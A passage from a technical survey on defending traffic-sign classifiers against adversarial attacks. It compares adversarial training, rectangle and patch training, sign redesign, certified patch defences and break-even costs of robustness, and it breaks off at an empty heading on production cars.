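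Scaling also has a limit that better training can't remove. Adversarial training assumes that the original label stays correct after every allowed change, but a large enough budget can turn one class into another, as with the two toy signs that an attacker could make identical. Tsipras and colleagues accept that changes of 0.125 per pixel, about 32/255, can change the true class of a CIFAR-10 image. Bartoldson and colleagues found signs of the problem even at 8/255. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and a small test with people suggested a similar ceiling for human viewers, because some attacked images no longer match their labels.

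The ceiling on accuracy under attack is well above present results, so wrong labels can explain only part of the remaining errors. The average distance between classes doesn't help much here either, because a perturbation budget that is harmless for most images may be too large for a few ambiguous ones.

### Changing the objective

Extra data and larger networks require more computation, so many researchers have looked for a better training objective instead. Wang and Liu found that after ordinary training, an attack changes class scores more for the images it flips to a wrong class than for those that resist it. After PGD training, the flipped images show the smaller changes. Wang and Liu conclude that the network has learned the flipped images too thoroughly and, by ignoring the attack as noise, learns too little about where the decision boundary should be.

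A simpler explanation for the same measurement is that an image close to the boundary flips after a small change in its scores, so flipped images could show smaller changes regardless of how well the network had learned them. Wang and Liu agree that the boundary lies closer to these images, but their comparison doesn't prove that excessive learning is the reason.

Their method, RPAT, adds a term that encourages the scores to change at a steady rate between the original image x and the attacked image x′. With m as the midpoint between the two and z as the list of scores, the loss is

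L(x′, y) + λ · ‖ (z(m) − z(x))/0.5 − (z(x′) − z(m))/0.5 ‖²

up to a constant factor. For the toy stop sign, the scores are 0.8, 0.35 and −0.1, which are evenly spaced, so the extra term is zero. The dip that FGSM training can leave, with scores of 1, −1 and 1, gives (−4 − 4)² = 64. The term therefore penalises an uneven score but leaves a steady one alone, even if it crosses the boundary.

Wang and colleagues, who include both developers of RPAT, studied images so close to the decision boundary that a perturbation of 0.8/255 could still change their classification after PGD training. Weakening the attacks on these images during training hardly changed the network's robustness, and a suitably reduced perturbation budget raised its clean accuracy. Much of the robustness was lost when they weakened the attacks on all the other images instead. Their method, RAAT, therefore uses a small fixed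 budget for images near the boundary. It also attacks two random variations of each image, such as different crops, and blends the results. Training then pushes the network's output for the blend towards the same blend of its outputs for the two unattacked variations.

The table shows how many percentage points these methods added to or took from small networks' results on CIFAR-10. It also includes A3, a module from Gonçalves and colleagues that rescales a network's internal signals.

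| Change | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training with RPAT | +0.28 | +1.26 |
| TRADES with RPAT | +0.35 | −0.15 |
| MART with RPAT | −2.49 | +0.33 |
| ReBAT with RPAT | +0.54 | +0.28 |
| PGD training replaced by RAAT | +0.77 | +1.20 |
| ReBAT with RAAT | +0.67 | +0.93 |
| PGD training with A3 | −0.67 | +3.00 |

Several of these changes improve both accuracies, so the original networks had not reached the limit of what their size and data allowed. But the gains are much smaller than those from extra images, and some are fragile. In *Robust Alignment*, combining ReBAT with RPAT gives 82.27% clean accuracy and 50.75% under AutoAttack, only 0.18 and 0.03 points higher than ReBAT alone.

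Another option is to combine an accurate network with a robust one. RobustBench lists one such mixture, MixedNUTS, with 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. A robust network of the same type as the one in MixedNUTS, also trained with 50 million generated images, has 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy on its own. The mixture gains about two points of clean accuracy and loses about one point of robust accuracy, but both networks have to run on every image.

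The measured size of such improvements depends on the attack. With A3, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose 9.54 points, from 49.12% to 58.66%, more than three times the gain under AutoAttack.

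## How well does adversarial training work on traffic signs?

Adversarial training works well on traffic signs when the attack used in training resembles the one the network later faces, and much less well otherwise. In one set of experiments on American signs, a network trained against PGD correctly labelled 87% of images when PGD could change every pixel slightly, but only 42.5% of stop signs when the attacker added simulated stickers. Training on small adversarial rectangles instead raised accuracy on the stickered signs to between 84% and 90.5%, but it somewhat reduced accuracy on clean images and gave little protection against PGD.

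### Small changes to every pixel

An early experiment on GTSRB shows how a weak test can overstate a defence's robustness. In *Building Robust Deep Neural Networks for Road Sign Detection*, Aung, Fadila and colleagues (2017) adversarially trained a network with four convolutional layers. They built the attack images on a second, shallower network, using FGSM and a method that changes a few influential pixels, and kept the settings that gave the least visible changes. They reasoned that a real attacker wouldn't know the car's network and would probably work with a simpler copy. That is plausible, but it makes the attack weaker, so a network that passes such a test may still fail against PGD that uses that network's own gradients.

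Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, ran a more demanding test on LISA. They chose the 16 classes with the best images, 3,509 for training and 1,148 for validation, and used LISA-CNN, the small network from the original sticker experiments. They trained it with seven-step PGD in stages. The first stage used ε = 4 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, and each later stage doubled ε and continued from the previous weights. Accuracy under 20-step PGD on all 16 classes was:

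| Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.69% | 89.54% | 61.58% | 24.65% | 5.14% |
| Up to ε = 4 | 99.13% | 96.95% | 91.90% | 56.53% | 12.02% |
| Up to ε = 8 | 98.72% | 96.68% | 93.64% | 76.22% | 28.13% |
| Up to ε = 16 | 96.95% | 95.03% | 92.51% | 86.76% | 54.01% |
| Up to ε = 32 | 65.63% | 53.83% | 50.78% | 46.08% | 36.49% |

Adversarial training with ε up to 8 did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. The small rise at ε = 4 amounts to five images and could be chance. Training with ε up to 16 caused 20 more mistakes on unaltered images and raised accuracy under attack at 8/255 by 62 percentage points. Doubling ε again, to 32, made the network unusable.

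The figures at 8/255 look fairly reliable. The network trained up to ε = 16 scored 87.63% when Wu and colleagues used seven attack steps, less than a point higher than with 20. At an attack budget of 16/255, however, increasing the steps from seven to 20 lowered its accuracy from 64.02% to 54.01%, so a still stronger attack would probably lower it further.

Results were much worse on a harder task evaluated with AutoAttack. In *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish seven prohibitory and warning signs, using SCORE, one of the leading adversarial training methods on RobustBench. Clean accuracy was 87.84%, and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 49.25%. A second method, DAJAT, reached 89.80% and 52.67%. The attack is only one possible reason for the gap between these figures and those on LISA. Shua and colleagues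 used synthetic images with up to eight distortions each, and tested on background scenes absent from training. Their classes also differ only in the symbol inside a red-bordered circle or triangle. The results resemble those of small networks on CIFAR-10, so the fixed design of signs isn't enough to make a classifier robust.

Some recent tests are still too weak to settle much. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, retrained YOLOv8, which is a detector and not a classifier, to find stop signs. They used 416 stored images from each of four sources: random noise, FGSM, Auto-PGD (the PGD variant in AutoAttack) and stickers. They then tested each retrained detector on images from the other sources. The scores below are mAP50, a measure of detection quality that counts a box as correct when it overlaps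 the true one sufficiently:

| Training images | Tested on noise | On FGSM | On Auto-PGD | On stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 70.49% | 72.65% | 95.09% | 88.97% |
| Noise | – | 89.27% | 95.62% | 83.98% |
| FGSM | 94.46% | – | 95.13% | 87.83% |
| Auto-PGD | 98.85% | 85.60% | – | 85.61% |
| Stickers | 55.13% | 40.78% | 88.13% | – |
| A quarter of each | 90.57% | 88.63% | 87.90% | 81.95% |

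Auto-PGD hardly affected the original detector, while the much cruder FGSM lowered its score considerably. This suggests the Auto-PGD attack failed, so the high scores under it aren't evidence of robustness. Training on random noise also improved the FGSM score by almost 17 points, although in the early digit experiments it gave almost no protection against newly generated FGSM examples. The results probably differ because the attack images here came from a stored set.

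Even a weak attack can reveal a failure, however, so two results in the table are informative. Training on stickers lowered the FGSM score from 72.65% to 40.78%. Every detector retrained on other images did worse on stickers than the original detector.

Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, combine the votes of three different networks instead of using adversarial training. The weight of each vote depends on how likely the network's mistakes are and how dangerous they would be, so reading "speed limit 20" as "speed limit 70" counts for more than confusing two warning signs. They report that the vote stayed more accurate than single networks under FGSM and PGD. The weighted vote is a sum of the networks' probabilities, so an attacker who knows all three networks can compute its gradient with respect to the pixels and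 use it to craft an attack. Testing such a system therefore requires running PGD on the combined output.

### Why PGD training fails against stickers

Wu and colleagues then attacked their networks with stickers. They took 40 stop signs from the validation images and used the sticker positions from the original attack, but they added the stickers digitally and accepted any wrong label as a success. The attacker knew the weights and could improve the pattern for up to 1,000 steps. For each method, the table shows the best setting they found:

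| Network | Clean, all 16 classes | Stop signs, unaltered | 10 attack steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.69% | 100% | 42.5% | 32.5% | 25% |
| PGD training up to ε = 16 | 96.95% | 97.5% | 57.5% | 45% | 42.5% |
| Randomized smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 98.22% | 100% | 70% | 64.5% | 62.5% |
| Rectangle training, gradient search | 95.82% | 100% | 85% | 85.5% | 84% |
| Rectangle training, full search | 92.51% | 100% | 92% | 92% | 90.5% |

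With one setting of PGD training, the network correctly classified seven more of the 40 altered signs than the ordinary network did. Most other settings gained hardly any. The comparison omits the version trained up to ε = 32 because that version mislabelled over 90% of the unaltered test signs. Its accuracy across all 16 classes was still 65.63%, so an average can hide an almost complete failure to recognise the most important sign.

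The network's accuracy under stickers may be only 42.5% because training on pixel-level attacks is the wrong preparation for them. Another possible explanation is that pixel-level attacks are so hard to resist that training on them never succeeds, but the same network had 86.76% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8, which supports the first explanation.

An artificial task from Tsipras and colleagues suggests how the mismatch arises. In this task, adversarial training makes a classifier rely on one strong feature and ignore 10,000 weak ones. A sticker makes large changes to a few inputs, much like an attacker who can change any one feature by 2. That attacker can fool the classifier by turning the strong feature from 1 to −1. The same change hardly affects a classifier that adds up the weak features, because their sum is about 300 and already varies by about 100. Training for robustness to small changes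 everywhere can therefore make a network more dependent on a few places that a sticker might cover.

In real networks, whether PGD training raises or lowers accuracy under a patch attack depends on the task. In a parallel experiment on face recognition by Wu and colleagues, it lowered accuracy from 80.69% to 48.26% when a patch covered 5% of the image. On signs, it raised accuracy under a patch of the same relative size.

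### Training on adversarial rectangles

To match the threat better, Wu and colleagues replaced the attack used in training with a *rectangular occlusion attack*, in which the attacker places one small rectangle anywhere on the image and fills it with any pattern. Real stickers have other shapes, but they too cover a limited area and can change the pixels there completely.

The attack must choose both a position and a pattern. Running PGD at every position would be far too slow for training, so Wu and colleagues separated the two choices:

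1. Slide a plain grey rectangle across the image, two pixels at a time, and compute the loss at each position.
2. Keep the position with the highest loss.
3. Run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle only. The budget of 127.5 in either direction from mid-grey covers the whole range from 0 to 255.

On a 32 by 32 pixel image, step 1 tries the grey rectangle at up to 256 positions. With 30 PGD steps, the attack needs about 256 forward passes and 30 gradient steps, whereas searching for the position and pattern together would need up to 7,680 gradient steps. A faster version computes the pixel gradient of the original image once, sums its squares inside each possible rectangle, and tries the grey rectangle only at the ten positions with the largest sums. Both versions can miss the worst case, because a pattern may do the most damage at a different position from a grey rectangle.

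The rest of the method is ordinary adversarial training. The rectangles measured 7 by 7 or 10 by 5 pixels, about 5% of the image. Five epochs of training were enough.

Against 1,000-step stickers, the faster search gave 84% accuracy and the full search 90.5%. Both are large gains over PGD training's 42.5%, even with only 40 test signs. The difference between the two searches is less certain, since each sign accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The headline figures also come from the best of several settings. Wu and colleagues tried two rectangle shapes, two searches and four numbers of PGD steps, and accuracy under the strongest stickers ranged from 71% to 90.5% across the 16 combinations. They compared the settings on the same 40 signs, so part of the best one's advantage may be luck. But even the worst combination did better than PGD training and smoothing.

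The network still recognised every unaltered stop sign, so it lost clean accuracy only on other signs. On the 1,148 validation images, the ordinary network made 15 mistakes, the network trained with the faster search made 48, and the one trained with the full search made 86. The figures of about 95% clean accuracy and 90% robust accuracy come from two different networks.

Training on rectangles also helped against shapes not used in training, including a triangle and a heart. It helped much less against PGD on all pixels. At ε = 8, the rectangle-trained networks had between 39% and 47% accuracy, compared with 24.65% for the ordinary network and 86.76% for the best PGD-trained one. At ε = 16, the benefit almost disappeared. A developer who expects both kinds of attack would need to train on both, but these results don't show how well that would work.

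### Larger patches and better-placed stickers

The sticker test used images of a single class. A second test, with an *adversarial patch*, covered the other signs as well. The attacker designs one square pattern that should make any sign look like a chosen class, and places it at a random position and angle. Wu and colleagues designed the patch on 15 images and applied it to all validation images outside the target class:

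| Network | No patch | 5% of image | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.38% | 75.87% | 58.62% | 40.68% | 33.10% | 22.47% |
| PGD training up to ε = 16 | 96.77% | 86.93% | 70.21% | 66.11% | 51.13% | 40.77% |
| Randomized smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 95.39% | 83.28% | 68.17% | 53.86% | 48.79% | 33.10% |
| Rectangle training, 30 PGD steps | 94.69% | 90.68% | 88.41% | 81.79% | 72.30% | 58.71% |
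| Rectangle training, 50 PGD steps | 94.69% | 90.33% | 89.29% | 78.92% | 70.21% | 58.54% |

When the attack covers 5% of the image, rectangle training is only about four percentage points better than PGD training. The difference grows to 18 points at 10%, even though the training rectangles covered only 5%. The two rows show results for the faster search. One network trained with the full search and 50 PGD steps had 82.49% accuracy at 5%, lower than the PGD-trained network's, so the choice of settings matters here too.

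This attack is milder than the sticker attack because a single pattern has to work on many signs and at random places, while the sticker attack adapted its pattern to each image. The ordinary network kept 75.87% accuracy under a 5% patch but only 25% under the strongest stickers. The patch results therefore apply more to a mass-produced sticker than to one an attacker prepares for a particular sign.

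Neither test lets the attacker choose the best position for each image. Shua and colleagues built an attack that does. It finds four positions where plain squares raise the loss most, and then optimises the colours of all four squares together. It covers about 5% of the image and did more damage than the fixed-position stickers, the universal patch and the rectangle attack itself. They then used rectangle training on their seven artificial sign classes:

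| Network after rectangle training | Clean accuracy | Under four well-placed stickers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.81% | 67.53% |
| MobileNet | 92.50% | 45.28% |

A third network, VGG, failed to train with this method. The dataset is not LISA, so the drop from 90.5% to 67.53% does not measure the effect of the attack alone. Still, a defence trained on one rectangle is clearly weaker against several stickers in chosen positions, and the LISA results probably overstate its robustness to an attacker who can choose where to place stickers.

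In 2020, Rao, Stutz and Schiele trained classifiers on GTSRB with adversarial patches, using an attack that adjusts both the position and the pattern of each patch. This made the networks markedly more robust to such patches without lowering clean accuracy. Patch training therefore need not reduce accuracy, although it did on LISA.

### Redesigning the signs

Unlike most defenders, a road authority can decide what the classes look like. Shua and colleagues add sign design to the min-max problem. Training then searches for the network and the sign designs that together give the lowest loss under attack. Shapes and red borders stay the same because they have legal meanings, but the symbols and their colours may change.

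To choose the symbols, they collected five alternative drawings for each of the seven classes, such as other silhouettes of a bicycle. They adversarially trained five networks for each alternative, which took 175 training runs for this step, and kept the drawing in each class with the highest average robust accuracy.

The colours have a gradient. Every step that turns a sign design into a training image, including the blur and the change of brightness, is differentiable. Backpropagation can therefore continue past the pixels to the colour of the symbol. The algorithm repeats four steps, one class at a time:

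1. Generate images with the current colours and train the network on part of them.
2. Attack the images of one class.
3. Compute the gradient of the attacked loss with respect to the colour of that class's symbol.
4. Move the colour by 0.01 against the gradient.

The designer uses the same backward pass as the attacker, but to lower the loss. The network has to keep training while the designer changes the colours, because a network that had finished training would already be most robust with the old ones.

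| Attack and network | Standard signs: clean / attacked | Redesigned signs: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack at 8/255, ResNet-18 | 87.84% / 49.25% | 93.47% / 74.43% |
| AutoAttack at 8/255, VGG | 87.98% / 48.55% | 93.34% / 73.88% |
| AutoAttack at 8/255, MobileNet | 77.29% / 28.09% | 89.33% / 60.58% |
| Four stickers, ResNet-18 | 95.81% / 67.53% | 97.11% / 83.86% |
| Four stickers, MobileNet | 92.50% / 45.28% | 95.58% / 69.86% |

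Clean and robust accuracy rose together in every case. Most of the gain came from the colours, and the optimised set worked better than either random colours or seven clearly different ones. This fits the view that some of the clean accuracy lost when a network is made robust is due to the task itself. When two classes look more different, the network can be less sensitive to the attacker's changes and still recognise the symbol.

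People could still read the new signs. In an online study with 108 valid participants, each person labelled 14 images after seeing a legend. Average accuracy was 94% for standard signs, 93% for the design that resists stickers and 90% for the design that resists AutoAttack. Only the drop to 90% was statistically significant. The larger obstacles are that the evidence comes from artificial images of seven classes, each design protects against one kind of attack, and cars would benefit only where the authorities had replaced the signs.

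### Training with descriptions instead of attacks

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, use no adversarial examples in training. Their method, LAMDA, starts with a model that describes each training sign in words, for example as an octagonal red sign. A second model turns the descriptions and the class names into lists of numbers, one fixed list per class. Two extra losses then guide the sign classifier:

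total loss = ordinary loss + λ · description loss + μ · name loss

The description loss pulls the network's internal features for an image towards the description of its class and away from the descriptions of other classes. The name loss compares the class scores with the similarity between class names, so that "speed limit 50" may share some score with "speed limit 30". After training, the car runs only the ordinary classifier.

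The test used three attacks that someone could carry out at the roadside: artificial shadows, beams of light and stickers. A selection of the results, before and after adding the two losses:

| Data and network | Clean | Light | Shadow | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 96.01% → 99.99% | 75.77% → 79.41% | 61.38% → 73.88% | 50.43% → 54.78% |
| GTSRB, vision transformer | 98.98% → 99.99% | 71.12% → 75.41% | 68.11% → 76.34% | 58.91% → 60.80% |
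| LISA, ResNet-34 | 98.56% → 99.44% | 42.27% → 55.48% | 58.36% → 64.81% | 56.75% → 64.64% |
| LISA, vision transformer | 98.85% → 99.82% | 43.26% → 44.73% | 60.17% → 70.32% | 43.60% → 46.45% |

All four networks tested on each dataset improved under all three attacks. But MohajerAnsari and colleagues generated the attack images using two other networks and did not attack the trained networks directly, which they name as future work. As in the 2017 GTSRB experiment, the gains show resistance to transferred images, but not how well the networks would withstand PGD run on their own weights.

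The comparison also favours the proposed defence. It covers nine other defences but leaves out adversarial training, because every method had to train on clean images. It applies randomized smoothing to a network not trained on noise, which lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy on LISA by 72 percentage points. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, a smoothed network trained on noise had a clean accuracy of 98.22% on the same dataset. The clean results need checking too, because all four GTSRB networks end at 99.99%. That would mean one or two mistakes on the full test set of 12,630 images, whereas the committee of networks that won the 2011 competition made about 68.

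A small test used a real "speed limit 35" sign with two printed bars covering about 19% of its surface. Researchers photographed it from four distances, the farthest about 4.6 metres. Four ordinary networks classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and four networks trained with LAMDA did so in 12 of 16. The test covered only one sign and four distances, and a moving car would need to read the sign from farther away.

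### A proof against one patch

All these accuracies under attack are upper bounds. *PatchCleanser*, a defence from 2022, can prove for a given image that no single patch up to a certain size changes the predicted label. It covers parts of the image with blank masks and compares the resulting labels. For a patch of 5 by 5 pixels on a 32 by 32 image, it uses 36 masks of 9 by 9 pixels, arranged so that at least one mask hides the patch completely, wherever the attacker puts it.

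Suppose the network labels the clean image correctly under every mask and every pair of masks, which makes 666 predictions. An attacker now adds a patch, and mask m happens to cover it. With m in place the patch is invisible, so the network still gives the correct label, with or without a second mask. The defence then reaches the correct answer as follows:

1. It labels the image under each mask. If all 36 labels agree, they agree with the label under m and are correct.
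2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose label is in the minority and adds every other mask in turn. It accepts the minority label only if that label never changes. A wrong label can't pass, because adding m hides the patch and restores the correct one.
3. If no minority label passes, it returns the most common label. The label under m would have passed had it been in the minority, so it must be the most common one, and the answer is correct.

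The proof needs all 666 predictions to be correct, which is difficult to achieve on traffic signs. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, covered GTSRB images with one mask at a time. The error rate was about 3% with a mask at the edge, but 50% to 59% with each of the four central masks, because these hid the digits or the symbol. The defence certified none of the 651 speed limit signs in their test.

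Their remedy is to train on masked images. For each training image, the algorithm picks two of the defence's masks at random, and half the time it picks one of them from the 16 central positions. The network trains on the masked image with its correct label, and no attack runs during training. The proof remains valid because the defence itself doesn't change.

| Network and training | Clean, no defence | Clean, with defence | Certified | With defence, under a patch |
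|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
| Small network, masked images | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, masked images | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

For the best network, true robust accuracy on the 2,000 test images lies between 60.0% and 85.7%. The upper figure could well fall under a stronger attack, because Saxena and colleagues designed the patch to fool the network without its defence and placed it at random.

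The reported loss in clean accuracy is 2.4 points for ResNet-50, but that compares two networks that both use the defence. A ResNet-50 without the defence reaches 99.2%, so the full loss is 5.5 points. The defence also needs at least 36 predictions per sign, and up to 666 when predictions under different masks disagree. The guarantee covers one square patch on 2.4% of the image, half the area used in the LISA experiments. The black and white stickers that fooled LISA-CNN in 2017 consisted of several separate pieces, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

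### Noise, shadows and fog

Cars encounter bad weather far more often than they encounter attackers, and adversarial training changes how a network handles both. The effect depends on the kind of disturbance and is most favourable for random noise. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the stop-sign detector's score on noisy images rose from 70.49% to 98.85% with training on Auto-PGD images and to 94.46% with training on FGSM images, but fell to 55.13% with training on stickers.

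The gain doesn't extend to every task. The same team retrained a network that estimates the distance to the car ahead, using a mixture of noise and three attacks. For cars within 20 metres, its average error under the strongest attack fell from 34 metres to 6. But for cars 60 to 80 metres away, its average error under random noise went from 0.14 metres before retraining to −43 metres after.

Chen and colleagues treat noise as a sign of poor conditions such as night, fog and rain. But fog mainly reduces contrast, and adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on low-contrast images. Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that, on CIFAR-10, it made networks more accurate on noisy and blurred photographs but less accurate on those with fog or low contrast.

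Adversarial training can make a network worse at recognising signs in fog. Suppose a symbol is brighter than its background by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε = 0.05 can brighten one pixel and darken its neighbour, creating a false difference of 0.1. A robust network has to ignore differences up to that size, much as the robust digit network of Mądry and colleagues removed pixel values below a threshold. If fog then reduces all contrast to 40%, the symbol's real difference shrinks from 0.2 to 0.08, and the network ignores the symbol too. An ordinary network with no threshold could still detect it.

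Shadows also change brightness over a wide area. One of the nine other defences tested alongside LAMDA trained the classifier on blurred and noisy images, without any attack. On GTSRB, this lowered accuracy under shadows by about 13 points for three of the networks and by 23 points for the vision transformer, while clean accuracy fell by only two to seven points. On LISA, the transformer again lost 23 points under shadows, and the other three networks changed by less than one point.

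## When is the lost accuracy worth accepting in a vehicle?

A car encounters far more unaltered signs than attacked ones, so a small loss of accuracy on unaltered signs can cause more mistakes than a large gain on attacked signs prevents. Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and how much more harm the mistakes they cause do than ordinary mistakes.

### The break-even rate of attack

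Let p be the share of signs on a car's route that carry an adversarial patch. Let C be the clean accuracy that robust training costs, and G the accuracy under attack that it gains. If all mistakes are equally bad, the two effects cancel out when

p · G = (1 − p) · C,  which gives  p = C / (C + G)

The patch experiments on LISA by Wu and colleagues give values for both C and G. Training on adversarial rectangles lowered clean accuracy from 98.38% to 94.69%, so C is 3.69 percentage points. With a patch covering a quarter of the image, it raised accuracy from 22.47% to 58.71%, so G is 36.24 points. The break-even share is 3.69/39.93, or about 9%. If fewer than about one sign in eleven carries such a patch, the robust network makes more mistakes in total than the ordinary one.

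No normal road has that many attacked signs. But an attacker can pick the sign and the moment, so a mistake under attack may be much more dangerous than an average one. If it costs k times as much, the break-even share becomes

p = C / (C + kG)

| Patch size | Gain G | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of image | 14.81 points | 19.9% | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 29.79 points | 11.0% | 1.2% | 0.12% |
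| 15% | 41.11 points | 8.2% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 20% | 39.20 points | 8.6% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 25% | 36.24 points | 9.2% | 1.0% | 0.10% |

With k = 100, one attacked sign in a thousand is enough to justify training against the larger patches. The break-even share is highest for small patches because the ordinary network still correctly classifies three quarters of the signs that carry them.

The ordinary network may be the wrong baseline, though. The network that Wu and colleagues trained with PGD up to ε = 8/255 had 98.96% clean accuracy and 35.10% accuracy under the largest patch, both higher than the ordinary network. The difference in clean accuracy is only about five images and could be chance, but this network gained some robustness with no visible loss of clean accuracy, so it is the better choice at any rate of attack. Compared with it, rectangle training loses 4.27 points of clean accuracy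 and gains 23.61 points under the largest patch, which raises the break-even share to about 15%. For the smallest patch, the break-even share is 49%. A developer who expects few attacks, and doesn't consider the mistakes they cause much worse than others, should choose the PGD-trained network over rectangle training.

The calculation treats p as fixed, but attackers may give up or change their method once they learn of a defence. It also assumes that the attacker can design the patch on the car's own network. A patch designed on a substitute network would probably lower the ordinary network's accuracy less, so G would be smaller and the break-even share higher. Rectangle training could be worthwhile even without attackers if it also helps a network classify the many signs that carry dirt or harmless stickers, but Wu and colleagues tested only adversarial patterns.

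### Losses that an average hides

C is an average over many kinds of sign, and the loss may fall mainly on a few of them. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, rectangle training with the full search caused 71 more mistakes on the 1,148 validation images than ordinary training. There are 16 classes, with an average of 72 images each, so the same loss could mean four or five extra mistakes in every class or one class that the network no longer recognises.

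None of the lost accuracy came from the 40 stop signs in the sticker test, so for them C was zero and robust training was worthwhile at any attack rate. By contrast, PGD training up to ε = 32/255 reduced accuracy on stop signs far more than on the average sign.

The patch test leaves out the class that the patch is meant to imitate, so its results help show how mistakes are distributed across classes. For the network trained with the faster search, clean accuracy was 95.82% on all 16 classes and 94.69% without that class. These percentages fit two mistakes on about 280 images in the left-out class and about 46 on the remaining 870 or so, which gives an error rate below 1% for that class and above 5% for the others combined. Training with the full search spread the mistakes more evenly, with about 19 in the left-out class and 67 elsewhere, so even the choice of search can change which signs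 lose accuracy.

A developer should therefore work out C and G for each class and weight each kind of mistake by its severity. Reading "speed limit 50" as "speed limit 30" slows the car down, while missing a stop sign can cause a collision. This is difficult for rare classes because, if the test set contains 20 images of a sign, a single mistake changes the measured accuracy for that sign by five percentage points.

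### A robot and a simulated car

Counting wrong labels doesn't show how a machine behaves when it acts on them. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested this behaviour on a four-wheeled robot that follows a person at about a metre. One network uses camera images to recognise the gestures that switch the robot on and off. Another maps 541 laser distance readings to one of seven movements.

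Researchers fine-tuned a robot's camera network with FGSM at ε = 0, 1 and 2, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, and ran each version through seven scenarios. Misread gestures switched the robot on or off twice at ε = 0, twice at ε = 1 and 18 times at ε = 2. Clean validation accuracy fell from 98.4% at ε = 0 to 92.8% at ε = 1 and 71.9% at ε = 2.

The bad result at ε = 2 reflects this training run more than robustness in general. The network classified only 32.5% of attacked training images correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among three classes. Lechner and colleagues had retrained only the last few layers, so the earlier layers could not adapt to the attack.

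For the laser network, interval bounds guaranteed that the robot never drives forward when an obstacle is less than 20 cm ahead. The mildest version of the guarantee applied only when three neighbouring beams detected the obstacle, and stricter versions applied even when just one did.

| Guarantee | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
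| Level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The network without a guarantee was the only one that completed every scenario, but an attacker could make it drive towards a large object 10 cm away. At levels 1 and 2, the robot failed only while moving forward, in situations close to those where the guarantee rules out forward motion. A theorem in the paper explains why errors gather outside the protected situations. If training pushes the loss below some value δ in all protected situations, but the average loss on ordinary data stays above δ, the protected situations are on average easier and the remaining errors lie mostly elsewhere. An average over all situations would hide this concentration of errors, just as an average over sign classes can.

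In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) repeated both tasks with newer methods and added a driving task, training 456 networks in all. They tried larger networks, vision transformers, smoother activation functions, a stronger penalty on large weights and *adversarial weight perturbation*, which disturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training.

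In the driving task, a network estimates the curvature of the road ahead from a camera image to steer a simulated car. Each network drove 100 runs in each of four conditions: summer, winter, autumn and night. The training data covered only summer and winter. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road. Most ordinarily trained networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs. No adversarially trained network drove safely at the larger training budgets, up to ε = 8/255, although the larger convolutional network and the vision transformer did better than the rest. Adversarial training also made driving markedly worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn. Ordinary training gave the best driving across the four conditions.

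The gesture task was more encouraging. Lechner and colleagues collected new images to estimate how the networks would do in practice, and measured accuracy under an iterated version of FGSM at ε = 8/255 on the older validation images:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy, new images | Accuracy under attack, validation images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial, ε = 4/255 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
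| Small vision transformer, ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large vision transformer, ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large vision transformer, adversarial with weight perturbation, ε = 8/255 | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Newer methods have reduced the share of images that must be attacked for robust training to break even. For the ResNet-50, robust training lowers accuracy on clean images by 24.9 points and raises it on attacked images by 74.7, so it breaks even when a quarter of the images are attacked. Replacing the best ordinary network, the small transformer, with the robust large transformer loses 5.2 points and gains 88.9, so the break-even share is between 5% and 6%. Both shares are rough, because clean and robust accuracy were measured on different images and a stronger attack would probably find more errors.

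The laser network improved less. Making it about 16 times larger raised accuracy by only a few points, and no version with a guarantee exceeded 80%, the level that seemed necessary in the earlier robot tests.

Lechner and colleagues conclude that adversarial training still loses about ten times as much accuracy as the new techniques recover. The large transformer doesn't fit that conclusion well, since it was slightly more accurate with adversarial training than without it. Neither study used the millions of generated images that have since reduced the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10. The driving result is still a reason for caution, because each output of a network that steers a car affects the next image it receives, so its mistakes can add up.

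### Attacks on production cars

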